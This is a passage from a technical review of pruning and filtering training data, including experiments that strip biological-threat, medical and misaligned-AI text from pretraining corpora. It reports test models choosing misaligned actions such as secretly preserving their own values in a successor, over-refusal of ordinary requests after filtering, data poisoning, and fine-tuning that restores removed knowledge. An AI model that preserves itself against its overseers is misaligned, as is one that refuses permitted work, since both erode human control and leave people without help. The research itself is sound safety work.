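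They proved that when data is abundant and the share to keep is fixed, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the labeller and the pruner are both nearly perfect. If the labeller is poor and the pruner is excellent, it is best to keep the easiest. This is because a labeller with a tilted boundary mislabels the inputs that fall between that boundary and the true one. Most of those inputs are close to the true boundary, so they are hard examples, and a dataset of only the hardest examples has an unusually large share of wrong labels.

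They also simulated pruning with little or much data and with a good or poor labeller. Keeping only hard examples reduced the error only when there was much data and a good labeller. In the other three cases, the student model did best when trained on all the examples. They found a similar result on ImageNet, where they trained a network, had it label images and select some of them, and trained a second network on the selection. Selecting easy images worked better when the first network had learned from 160,000 images, and selecting hard images worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

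Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain why fine-tuning a language model on less data can raise its average score in mathematics but lower its score on the hardest problems. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully selected problems scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, while one fine-tuned on 114,000 problems scored 50.2%. But on the hardest AIME questions, a model scored 28.4% after training on 1,000 examples and 64.9% after a million. They suggest that the base model is a good labeller for most of the questions and a poor one for the hardest. The explanation is plausible but fairly loose, because the results come from several projects with different data, and in the projects with small selected sets a stronger model wrote the solutions. A developer who looked only at the average score would have chosen the small dataset and might never have noticed the loss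 on the hardest questions.

These papers had suggested that keeping hard examples was best, but they covered only part of the problem. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proved which rule is best among all those based on an example's distance from the pruner's boundary, and how many examples to keep. With perfect labels, a perfect pruner and far more examples than dimensions, the best number to keep is about twice the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and a million examples, the best choice is to discard about 998,000 of them. By the paper's formulas, the error is then about 0.02%, compared with about 0.8% for a student trained on all the examples.

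The best examples to keep lie in two thin bands near the boundary, with a small gap at the boundary itself. Keeping the hardest examples, with no gap, makes the error about 16% higher, though it falls at the same rate. When examples are very scarce, keeping the easiest 54% is best, but this helps little. With 100 dimensions for every example, it reduces the error from about 47.5% to 47.1%.

The large gain with abundant data depends partly on how the student learns. Dohmatob's student minimises squared error, which penalises even answers that are too far on the correct side of the boundary, so easy examples can make it worse. Its error falls in proportion to 1/√*P* without pruning and 1/*P* with the best pruning, whereas Sorscher and colleagues' student reaches 1/*P* without pruning. The proof also requires the pruner to use the true boundary, and a developer with a filter that good would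 have little need for reviewers.

### The best filter depends on the compute budget

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train it for longer, or both. If a strict filter has left little data, longer training means repeating the same examples. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, tested the effect of this repetition on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and kept the roughly 10% whose captions best matched their images, using a filter like the one used for LAION's public dataset.

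After training on 128 million samples (counting repeats), the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate on average across 18 tasks than the one trained on unfiltered data. Its lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered-data model was better. By that point, the filtered-data model had been trained on each of its pairs about 35 times. Goyal and colleagues describe an example's usefulness as having a half-life, so each repeat improves the model less than the one before. Eventually, new examples of lower quality improve the model more than another repeat of the best ones.

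Repetition has a similar effect on language models. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compared training on the best 1% of documents, by a quality score, with training on the next-best 9%. Training on the smaller set gave better results at first, but by 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) it gave a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the larger set.

Larger training runs do better with less pruning even when no document is repeated, so repetition isn't the whole explanation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 language models, each trained on any given document only once. The researchers ranked web text by its similarity to questions from standard tests and kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of it. The best share rose from 3% for a training run of 10²⁰ FLOPs (arithmetic operations, the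 usual measure of training compute) to 30% for one of 10²³. By their fitted formula, a developer with sixteen times the compute should keep twice the share of the text. The best share rose much more slowly when the researchers kept the model the same size and only trained it for longer, so larger models seem to learn more from varied, messy text than small ones do.

In the most extreme test, models with 330 million parameters or more did best on unfiltered data if they trained for long enough. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version and on the full sample, repeating the data as often as it helped. After 100 billion tokens of training, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters,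 still did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the filtered versions.

Mohri and colleagues even added documents whose words they had shuffled. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on a mixture with twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text than when trained on the ordinary text alone. Shuffling leaves related words such as "France" and "Paris" in the same document, and a large enough model can apparently learn from that.

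Developers still have reason to filter for quality now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They also expect false statements to be an exception, since a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it. In a small check on four exam subjects, they found more than ten times as many documents supporting the right answers as contradicting them, so ordinary web text may not contain enough falsehoods for this to matter much.

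These studies imply that *V* in the cost rule changes with the size of the training run. A developer who sets a quality threshold for a small model and reuses it for a much larger one will probably discard too much data.

### Why rare examples can matter so much

Average redundancy is a poor guide to the value of an unusual example. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) explains why with a model in which each class consists of many subpopulations, such as kingfishers seen from behind in the class "bird". A few subpopulations are common, but there is a long tail of rare ones, many of which appear only once in the training data.

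Suppose a dataset of *n* photographs has only one kingfisher seen from behind, and a classifier can't infer its label from the other photographs. The classifier can then get such birds right only by memorising that one label. Doing so noticeably reduces future errors if such birds make up about 1/*n* of all photographs, but not if the photograph is an oddity that will never recur. A single photograph isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the classifier has to fit both kinds to get the recurring kind right.

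Feldman calculated how much a classifier's error rate rises if it doesn't fit examples that are the only one from their subpopulation. The calculation uses 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A classifier that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

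Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They defined the memorisation of an example as

(chance of getting its label right after training with it) − (chance of getting its label right after training without it).

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" gave each training image a memorisation score, which measures how much more likely a network is to classify the image correctly if it was trained on it. It estimated the scores by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing the networks that had seen an image with those that hadn't. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

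They also looked for single training images that strongly affected a test image. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on just one training image. They then removed all the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from the 888 affected test images, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

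Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100 and exaggerate the effect. Most pairs had weaker links, between images that looked similar but came from different sets of photographs. There is less evidence for language. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) ran the first such test on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts it as support for the theory. The survey also warns that memorising can make a model worse if many labels are wrong.

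A loss like this is easy to miss. If a group makes up 1% of a test set and its accuracy falls from 72% to 45%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.27 points, which is less than the variation between two training runs on ImageNet. The developer has to test the group separately to see the loss, as with the Welsh documents in a sample audit.

### A wrong label and a rare example can get the same score

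Suppose a safety dataset contains two requests labelled "harmful". One asks for a cake recipe and is mislabelled. The other asks for a nerve agent, using slang that appears nowhere else in the dataset, and is labelled correctly. A classifier trained on the rest of the data gives each request a 5% chance of being harmful.

A common measure of loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the stated label, is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, for both requests. EL2N would also be the same, because it depends only on the label and the predicted probabilities. If the classifier learns both labels once it trains on them, their memorisation scores will be about equal too. A rule that removes everything with a loss above 2.5 therefore deletes both the mistake and what may be the only example of the slang, while a rule that keeps hard examples keeps both.

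This happens with real data as well. Feldman and Zhang found that the images with high memorisation scores were a mixture of unusual images and mislabelled ones. *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* (2022) gives the example of a porcupine labelled "hedgehog". A leopard labelled "cat" is fairly easy to detect because the dataset has many cats. But if the dataset has few hedgehogs, a real hedgehog can look almost as out of place as the porcupine, and the classifier's confidence no longer separates the two.

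Better scores can help separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) tested detection methods on images researchers had deliberately made hard or mislabelled. Most methods were good at either removing wrong labels or keeping hard examples. Only the paper's own method, which is based on an example's distance from the centre of its class, was good at both. A developer could run a similar test before relying on a score. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) describes a suitable dataset, with 60% typical examples, 20% unusual ones and 20% with shuffled labels, so that researchers know which examples a method should remove.

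Even a better score depends on having something to compare an example with. Software can find the mislabelled cake recipe because the dataset has many other recipes labelled "safe". The dataset has nothing similar to the request in slang, so the evidence has to come from a person who knows the slang or a model that learned it elsewhere. Human review is therefore probably most useful for high-loss examples with few close neighbours, while software can handle more of the errors in common kinds of text.

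The cost rule supports this for small labelled datasets. If half of the high-loss examples are mislabelled, *p* is 50%, well within the range where the rule recommends reviewing a valuable example. A reviewer can also correct a wrong label, so the example can be kept.

### A useful example can still be harmful

All these studies count an example as valuable if it reduces a model's error on some test. By that standard, a clear and accurate protocol for growing a dangerous virus is valuable training data. Difficulty scores won't identify such text as dangerous, because it can be easy or hard for a model to predict. Developers can use pruning scores to find redundant examples and possible labelling errors, but they need a separate check for danger.

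The results on compute also don't justify weaker safety filters for larger models. A large model that can learn from shuffled web pages can probably also learn from a dangerous paragraph on a badly written page. More compute may therefore increase *H* as well as *V*, and only experiments that measure what a model has learned about the dangerous subject can show which grows faster.

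## Experiments with fully automatic pretraining filters

The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to train two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and give both the same tests. The filter has worked if the second model scores lower on the dangerous subject and about the same on everything else. Several teams have run such experiments on small and medium-sized models. Some had people label examples or read samples of flagged text, but none had people judge every flagged document. The experiments therefore compare automatic removal with no removal and can't show whether human review would have done better.

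### Removing text on biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion formed a final phase with many more scientific papers. The strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The weak filter treated the web text the same way but added the classifier in the final phase, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. The models trained on filtered data repeated a little text to reach the same number of tokens.

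O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

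The table gives the scores in percent. "Both" means the blocklist followed by the classifier.

| Filter for web text | Filter for final phase | Target, multiple choice | Target, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Both | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
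| Both | Both | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Both | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions. The strong filter cut that margin by about 42% and the weak filter by half. On the separately rated answers, the strong-filter model did no better than guessing.

The general tests cover exam subjects, everyday physical reasoning and text comprehension. The weak filter's gain of 1.8 points on them is probably not real. Nearly all of it comes from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% in this comparison, but the paper also gives 51.9% for an unfiltered model in a separate experiment. With one training run per filter, differences of a point or two in the average mean little.

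The table also shows that the second check had little downside. Using the classifier throughout, instead of the blocklist alone, raised the average score on the two target tests by only 0.6 points. In the final phase, the classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the blocklist alone would have deleted. Even when the team ran the classifier on all the flagged text, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

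O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them further on 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Even further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

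Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the team put a passage containing the answer in front of the question, the filtered models did well. A dangerous document is therefore somewhat less important to remove if the finished model will be able to search the web and find it there. (O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could also find the document without the model.)

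### What the filter deleted

The team published random samples of the documents that the weak filter had deleted from the final phase. Many are medical papers, such as a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients. Whether a developer should remove these is debatable. Others are plain mistakes:

- a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19
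- a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the organisers cancelled because of the pandemic
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering
- a set of sentences to translate into French, one of them about drought monitoring

Among the documents that failed both checks, O'Brien and colleagues found that text on the economic and social effects of COVID-19 was a common source of mistakes, and that most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, were probably harmless. They suspect that translation exercises caused errors because they had trained the classifier only on English.

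The weak filter removed as many documents as it did partly because its threshold was low, at 0.0105. A version with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 2.02% of the final-phase documents, so about three in five of the documents that the weak filter deleted must have scored below 0.5. The table of benchmark results doesn't include the model trained with the laxer filter, so it is unclear how much dangerous knowledge that filter would have let through.

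Documents in that middle range are natural candidates for human review, since their classifier scores were inconclusive. The final phase drew on about 89 million documents, so the range contains roughly 2.6 million. At a minute each, reading them would take about 22 person-years and, at $30 an hour, cost $1.3 million. The computing contract for all the project's pretraining runs was $476,000. Full review is hard to justify at that price, but auditing a sample of 400 documents from the range would take a day and could show whether to raise the threshold.

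### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues tried six methods of finding text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute counted names from a list of those that called for extra caution. Another trained a "canary" model on harmful text and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The two best methods applied written rules about harmful content, one by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other by training a much smaller model on labelled examples.

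The team had no documents with known labels for comparing the methods, so they generated some by having a language model answer harmless science questions and harmful weapons questions. On these documents, the prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small trained model 0.94. (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned it with the small model and tested whether the prompted model was useful as a second step.

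Adding a second step made the filter worse. The model trained on the doubly filtered text did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filter. The small rise may be noise, but the filter clearly wasn't working. A second step can normally only return flagged documents to the corpus, and this one presumably returned those that helped the model answer the harmful questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages were too different from the synthetic documents, and that a prompt may be a poor way to convey a subtle definition of harm.

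The second step worked better for O'Brien and colleagues, perhaps because they trained their classifier partly on about 75,000 real web documents that the blocklist had flagged and another language model had labelled. A developer can test a second step with little effort by having people read a few hundred of the documents it sends back. Reading only what the filter still removes is unlikely to reveal this failure.

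With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the margin over the 25% expected from guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered model scored as well as a person who knows 8% of the answers and guesses the rest, compared with 12% for the unfiltered model. Some of the remaining margin may come from shortcuts such as picking the longest answer, since the questions came from the same family of tests as WMDP-Bio.

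The team found no significant loss in prose, code or general exam questions at this threshold, and the results for mathematics were noisy across thresholds. Performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell most when they made the filter too aggressive. They added documents from a larger pool to the filtered corpus so that both models trained on the same number of examples. They do not report what share of documents the filter removed, so it is hard to judge how much text they had to remove to get the three-point difference.

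### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting a whole vaccine article because of one flagged paragraph wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that corrects documents automatically by removing only the flagged tokens.

Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. The filter worked as follows:

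1. Run sample documents through an existing language model and split its internal activity into thousands of features, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder.
2. Have other language models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, about 600 in all.
3. Label a token as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features, then extend the label to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one. This catches the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
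4. Train a small classifier on these labels and run it over the corpus.
5. During training, either replace the medical tokens with a placeholder or let the model read them without learning to predict them.

No one labelled the classifier's training examples, but Rathi and Radford chose the settings for step 3 mostly by looking at the results.

For the largest model, removing whole documents had the same effect on medical text as training an unfiltered model with about a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual tokens was equivalent to using less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. The differences in loss are less dramatic than these ratios, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. But the token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their free-form answers to patients' questions were almost always wrong.

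The token filter slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other subjects. Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by varying the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and training a model with 521 million parameters at each setting. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced biology knowledge less than removing documents did.

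After being trained to refuse medical questions and answer everything else, the largest document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The models trained with token filtering rarely refused ordinary requests after the same training. Deleting whole documents could therefore make refusals harder to train for a developer who relies on them as a second safeguard.

### A filter for stories about dangerous AI

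In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model behaves worse because its training data contains so much text about badly behaved AI. They built a deliberately broad filter to remove such text from the training data of another 6.9-billion-parameter model. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a later phase, and they replaced the removed text by repeating documents from the rest of the corpus.

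The filter used a list of terms and no classifier. It removed any document that mentioned "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer" even once. It also removed any document that contained both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "dangerous" or "goals". These rules would presumably remove a manual for electrical transformers and a school's page on the goals of its robotics club.

Tice and colleagues wanted the filter to catch everything relevant. They labelled 529 documents themselves, 230 of which described misaligned AI or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people, and aimed for a list that caught all 230 while removing less than 10% of the corpus. Because they designed the list around these documents, catching all 230 would be weak evidence of its recall on other text. A fairer test would use documents that nobody had consulted while writing the list.

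The filtered model chose misaligned actions less often. The team gave the models invented situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly preserving the model's own values in a successor. On one set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, the rates were 40% and 22%.

Adding text worked much better than removing it. When the team kept the whole corpus and mixed in about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, the rates fell to 9% and 6%. Filtering the corpus as well helped only a little more, and most of that extra benefit disappeared after the models went through the usual chatbot training.

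After that chatbot training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 across seven general tests and the unfiltered one 0.49. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of spelling and other character-level skills, though again each model was trained only once. Tice and colleagues warn that their rule-based approach is probably unsuitable for production models. They think filtering adds too little benefit on top of the added documents to justify the work and the risk of losing useful text.

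O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filters work better against precise facts, which only a few documents contain, than against general tendencies such as toxicity. The results from Tice and colleagues only partly fit this view, because their filter did reduce a tendency, although removing data was a clumsier way to do so than adding good examples.

### Do missed documents undo a filter?

Every filter misses something, and a large model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that get through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish. They trained models with 64 million parameters and filtered out the Spanish stories, except for a known share that they let through. The models' Spanish improved quickly even when the filter missed only a small share.

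By the paper's figures, the stories contained roughly 720 million tokens of Spanish, so even a filter that missed only 1% would let through about 7 million. Those tokens would all be Spanish, whereas a web page that gets past a biology filter may contain only a sentence or two of dangerous material.

The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that a filter can miss many documents on some subjects without the model learning much about them. If one in a hundred of their web documents contained the targeted knowledge, and the blocklist missed 2% of these, as it did on the test set, about 82,000 such documents would have stayed in the corpus. Yet the model scored no better than chance when it rated the answers separately. Either the subject is much rarer than one in a hundred, or the missed documents taught the model very little. Both are plausible, because a document with fewer than two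 blocked terms is unlikely to be a detailed protocol.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of errors by flipping some of their filter's decisions at random. Their best classifier already disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. A small increase in errors from there made the filter much less effective, and each further increase did less additional damage. They could make up for errors by lowering the threshold for removal, because an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves some of everything else, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. But the more aggressive filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

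Better labels also help, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that people could supply them without marking individual words. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. Poor labels hurt document classifiers more than token classifiers. A large document classifier trained on labels from a small, weak one was less accurate than the small one, while a large token classifier trained the same way was more accurate than the small one that supplied its labels. If this holds for other subjects, a developer who filters whole documents should check the filter's training labels more carefully.

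#### Confining knowledge instead of removing it

Shilov and colleagues proposed a method that tolerates missed documents. In the Spanish experiment, it worked like this:

1. Reserve a small part of the model for Spanish, in this case one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer.
2. When training on a story labelled Spanish, update only the reserved part.
3. When training on a story labelled English, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
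4. When training on a story with no label, update the whole model.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

The missed Spanish stories go through step 4, when the reserved part already handles Spanish, so that part absorbs most of what the model learns from them. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. The finished model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the missed text. The share that leaked into the rest of the model was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

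They repeated the test on English Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model and biology as the subject to remove. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Their method kept out more biology than either filter and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. It needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. The developer also gets two models from one training run, since the version before step 5 still has the knowledge and could go to trusted users.

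#### What happens in larger models

Shilov and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that a small and roughly constant number of maliciously written documents can influence a model however large it is. Attackers design those documents to be influential, so ordinary documents that a filter misses may not have the same effect.

So far, filters have been more effective on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found it in models of up to 5 billion. Larger models learn more from text on a specialised subject, so a model that never sees the text falls further behind one that does. This suggests that the harm from a dangerous document grows with compute, and that a filter is therefore worth more in a larger training run.

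In the same study, filtering depended heavily on labels. When only half of the training data was labelled, the study's own modular method kept the excluded knowledge out much better than filtering did. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous ability from a handful of documents.

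Someone with access to a filtered model can also train the missing knowledge back in, and estimates of how much text this takes vary widely. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters matched an unfiltered one on medical text after training on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens to undo their weak filter, and O'Brien and colleagues' models still showed resistance at 305 million. These figures aren't directly comparable because the experiments differ in subject, model size, training settings and test, but they suggest that a result for one subject is a poor guide to how much training it takes to undo a filter for another.

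*DETER* also uses the removed text, by training the model against the most medical part of it. Catching up then took 2.09 million tokens, which is still very little but about twenty times as much as with filtering alone. A developer who has permanently deleted the flagged documents can't use this method.

### The price of high recall

Some of these teams accepted so many wrong removals mainly because they feared missing documents. O'Brien and colleagues say they deliberately over-filtered, and Tice and colleagues gave up precision for recall. This makes sense for an experiment, because if a model trained on the filtered data still shows knowledge of the subject, nobody can tell whether filtering doesn't work or the filter missed too much. Losing some harmless web pages doesn't spoil the result in the same way.

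A developer with a product has to accept the loss, so the balance may be different. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which they detected no significant harm to useful abilities, and their filter had a smaller effect. Rathi and Radford set the threshold for their main results to balance precision and recall.

In the two experiments that allow a comparison, the last gains in recall added little protection. The blocklist alone was only 0.6 points better at keeping out biological threats than the blocklist followed by a classifier. On Wikipedia, the strict filter removed three whole subjects that the weak one kept, but an attacker then needed only about 8% more tokens to restore the model's knowledge of biology (92 million instead of 85 million). A more precise second check therefore seems worthwhile, provided someone has tested it on real documents.

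Some data is much easier to filter precisely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. Software can apply this rule using a virus's recorded host, without interpreting any prose. By contrast, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) questions whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even a perfect reader could not cleanly separate the harmful hacking documents from the useful ones.

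### Losses that broad benchmarks miss

Every team reported little or no loss on general benchmarks, but these benchmarks can fail to cover what a filter removes. The four general tests in the biological experiment date from 2016 to 2020, so they can hardly include questions about the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. Text on those effects was among the material the filter most often removed by mistake. A model could know almost nothing about how the pandemic affected oil prices or college sport and still get the same scores.

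Broad averages also dilute a loss in one subject, as they do for small groups of images. On MMLU, the main exam test in these experiments, a 20-point drop in one of the 57 subjects would lower an equally weighted average by about a third of a point. The unfiltered model's score in the biological experiment differed by more than that between two tables of the same paper. O'Brien and colleagues left questions on virology, the subject most at risk, out of both of their more detailed general scores because they overlapped with the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. That is reasonable, but those scores therefore don't reflect any loss of harmless virology knowledge.

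The teams that tested neighbouring subjects separately found losses. Rathi and Radford found a small one in biology, and Chen and colleagues found one in chemistry and biology when their filter was too aggressive. On Wikipedia, even the weak filter made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, although it kept nearly all the articles on them. The same filter made the model slightly better at culture, geography and history, because those subjects made up more of its training. These gains would partly hide the losses in an average over all subjects.

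Both teams replaced the deleted documents in some form, so their benchmarks measure the effect of swapping documents, not of losing them. Swapping is easy when the web offers plenty of substitutes, but a developer with a small collection of Welsh texts, or of expert answers on a rare disease, may have nothing to replace deleted documents with.

A better test would start from the deleted documents. People could read a sample, pick out the harmless ones, and have a language model write questions that those documents answer. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar method to produce 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, but their questions tested for dangerous knowledge. Questions drawn from wrongly deleted documents would show whether a model trained without them had learned the same facts elsewhere, and so whether having people rescue such documents would be worth the effort.

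## Experiments that compare removal with correction

A wrong label is easier to repair than a dangerous document. Changing "harmful" to "safe" takes one word, and the example can then be as useful as any other. But if the change is wrong, the dataset is worse than if the example had been deleted. To find the best option, someone would have to take one set of flagged examples and train one model after deleting them, another after software relabels them, and a third after people relabel them. Most experiments cover only part of this comparison, so a developer has to combine results from several.

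### Classifiers that vote on each label

In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011, first published in 1999), Brodley and Friedl tested removal alone, using three simple classifiers as a filter. They split the training data into four parts, trained the classifiers on three parts, and used them to predict the labels in the fourth. They repeated this for each part, so every example had three predictions from classifiers that hadn't seen it. A majority filter removes an example if at least two of the three predictions differ from its label, while a consensus filter removes it only if all three do.

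The consensus filter removes fewer good examples but keeps more of the mislabelled ones. Brodley and Friedl measured this on five datasets, including satellite measurements labelled by type of vegetation. They swapped some labels between classes that experts said people often confuse, so they knew which labels were wrong. The table gives the results for the satellite data when about 14% of the labels were wrong. One of the classifiers, used alone, removed 24% of the good examples and kept 24% of the wrong labels. The "independent" rows show what three such classifiers would do if their mistakes were unrelated.

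| Filter | Good examples removed | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, independent mistakes | 15% | 15% |
| Majority, measured | 20% | 18% |
| Consensus, independent mistakes | 1% | 56% |
| Consensus, measured | 7% | 42% |

The real consensus filter removed about five times as many good examples as independent classifiers would have. Apparently the three classifiers tended to stumble over the same examples. A developer who has three language models vote on a label should expect something similar. (Some of the "good" examples may also have been mislabelled from the start, since nobody had checked the original labels.)

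A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, was right 87.3% of the time before the team added errors and 76.5% afterwards. The consensus filter raised this to 82.8% and the majority filter to 85.0%. The majority filter removed about 350 more good examples than the consensus filter, but it did better because it also removed about 100 more wrong labels. Keeping a wrong label therefore seems to have hurt this classifier more than losing three good examples.

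The filters failed badly on a dataset of bush fires in Australia, where the task was to predict each day's fire severity. The training data had 2,481 days without a fire and 972 with one. Before the team had added any errors, the majority filter removed all but 49 of the fire days. The accuracy of a decision tree then rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, even though it had few fires left to learn from. About 70% of the days had no fire, so a classifier can score that well by never predicting one.

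Brodley and Friedl mention correction only as future work. They suggest changing a label when all the classifiers agree on the same alternative, and deleting the example when the classifiers disagree about what the label should be.

### Confident learning

A classifier can be more confident about some classes than others, and a simple vote ignores this. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, proposed a method that adjusts for it:

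1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it give probabilities for the rest, rotating the parts as above.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the examples labelled with it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Look for examples whose probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold. If an example reaches several thresholds, use the class with the highest probability.
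4. Count how often each label seems to stand for each true class, and scale the counts to match the number of examples with each label. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
5. Rank the suspects, for instance by how far the probability of the stated label falls below that of the best alternative, and remove the worst.

Suppose a classifier gives requests labelled "harmful" an average probability of 90% for that class, and requests labelled "safe" an average of 70% for theirs. These averages serve as the thresholds for suspecting that a label is wrong. If a request labelled "harmful" gets 75% for "safe", its label is suspect because 75% is above the threshold for "safe". The same score for "harmful" wouldn't make a "safe" label suspect, because the classifier tends to give "harmful" high probabilities and the threshold for that class is therefore 90%.

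Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method can find all the wrong labels and no others even when the probabilities are somewhat inaccurate, provided the errors don't move them across the thresholds. The proof also assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on an example's true class. This assumption probably doesn't hold for safety data, because annotators dispute the "safe" label much more often when the writer has hidden what they want, as shown in the earlier figures on disguised requests.

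In tests on small photographs with deliberately wrong labels, removing the photographs suspected of being mislabeled worked better than seven other ways of learning from faulty labels. The tests did not include having people relabel those photographs.

### When people checked the flags

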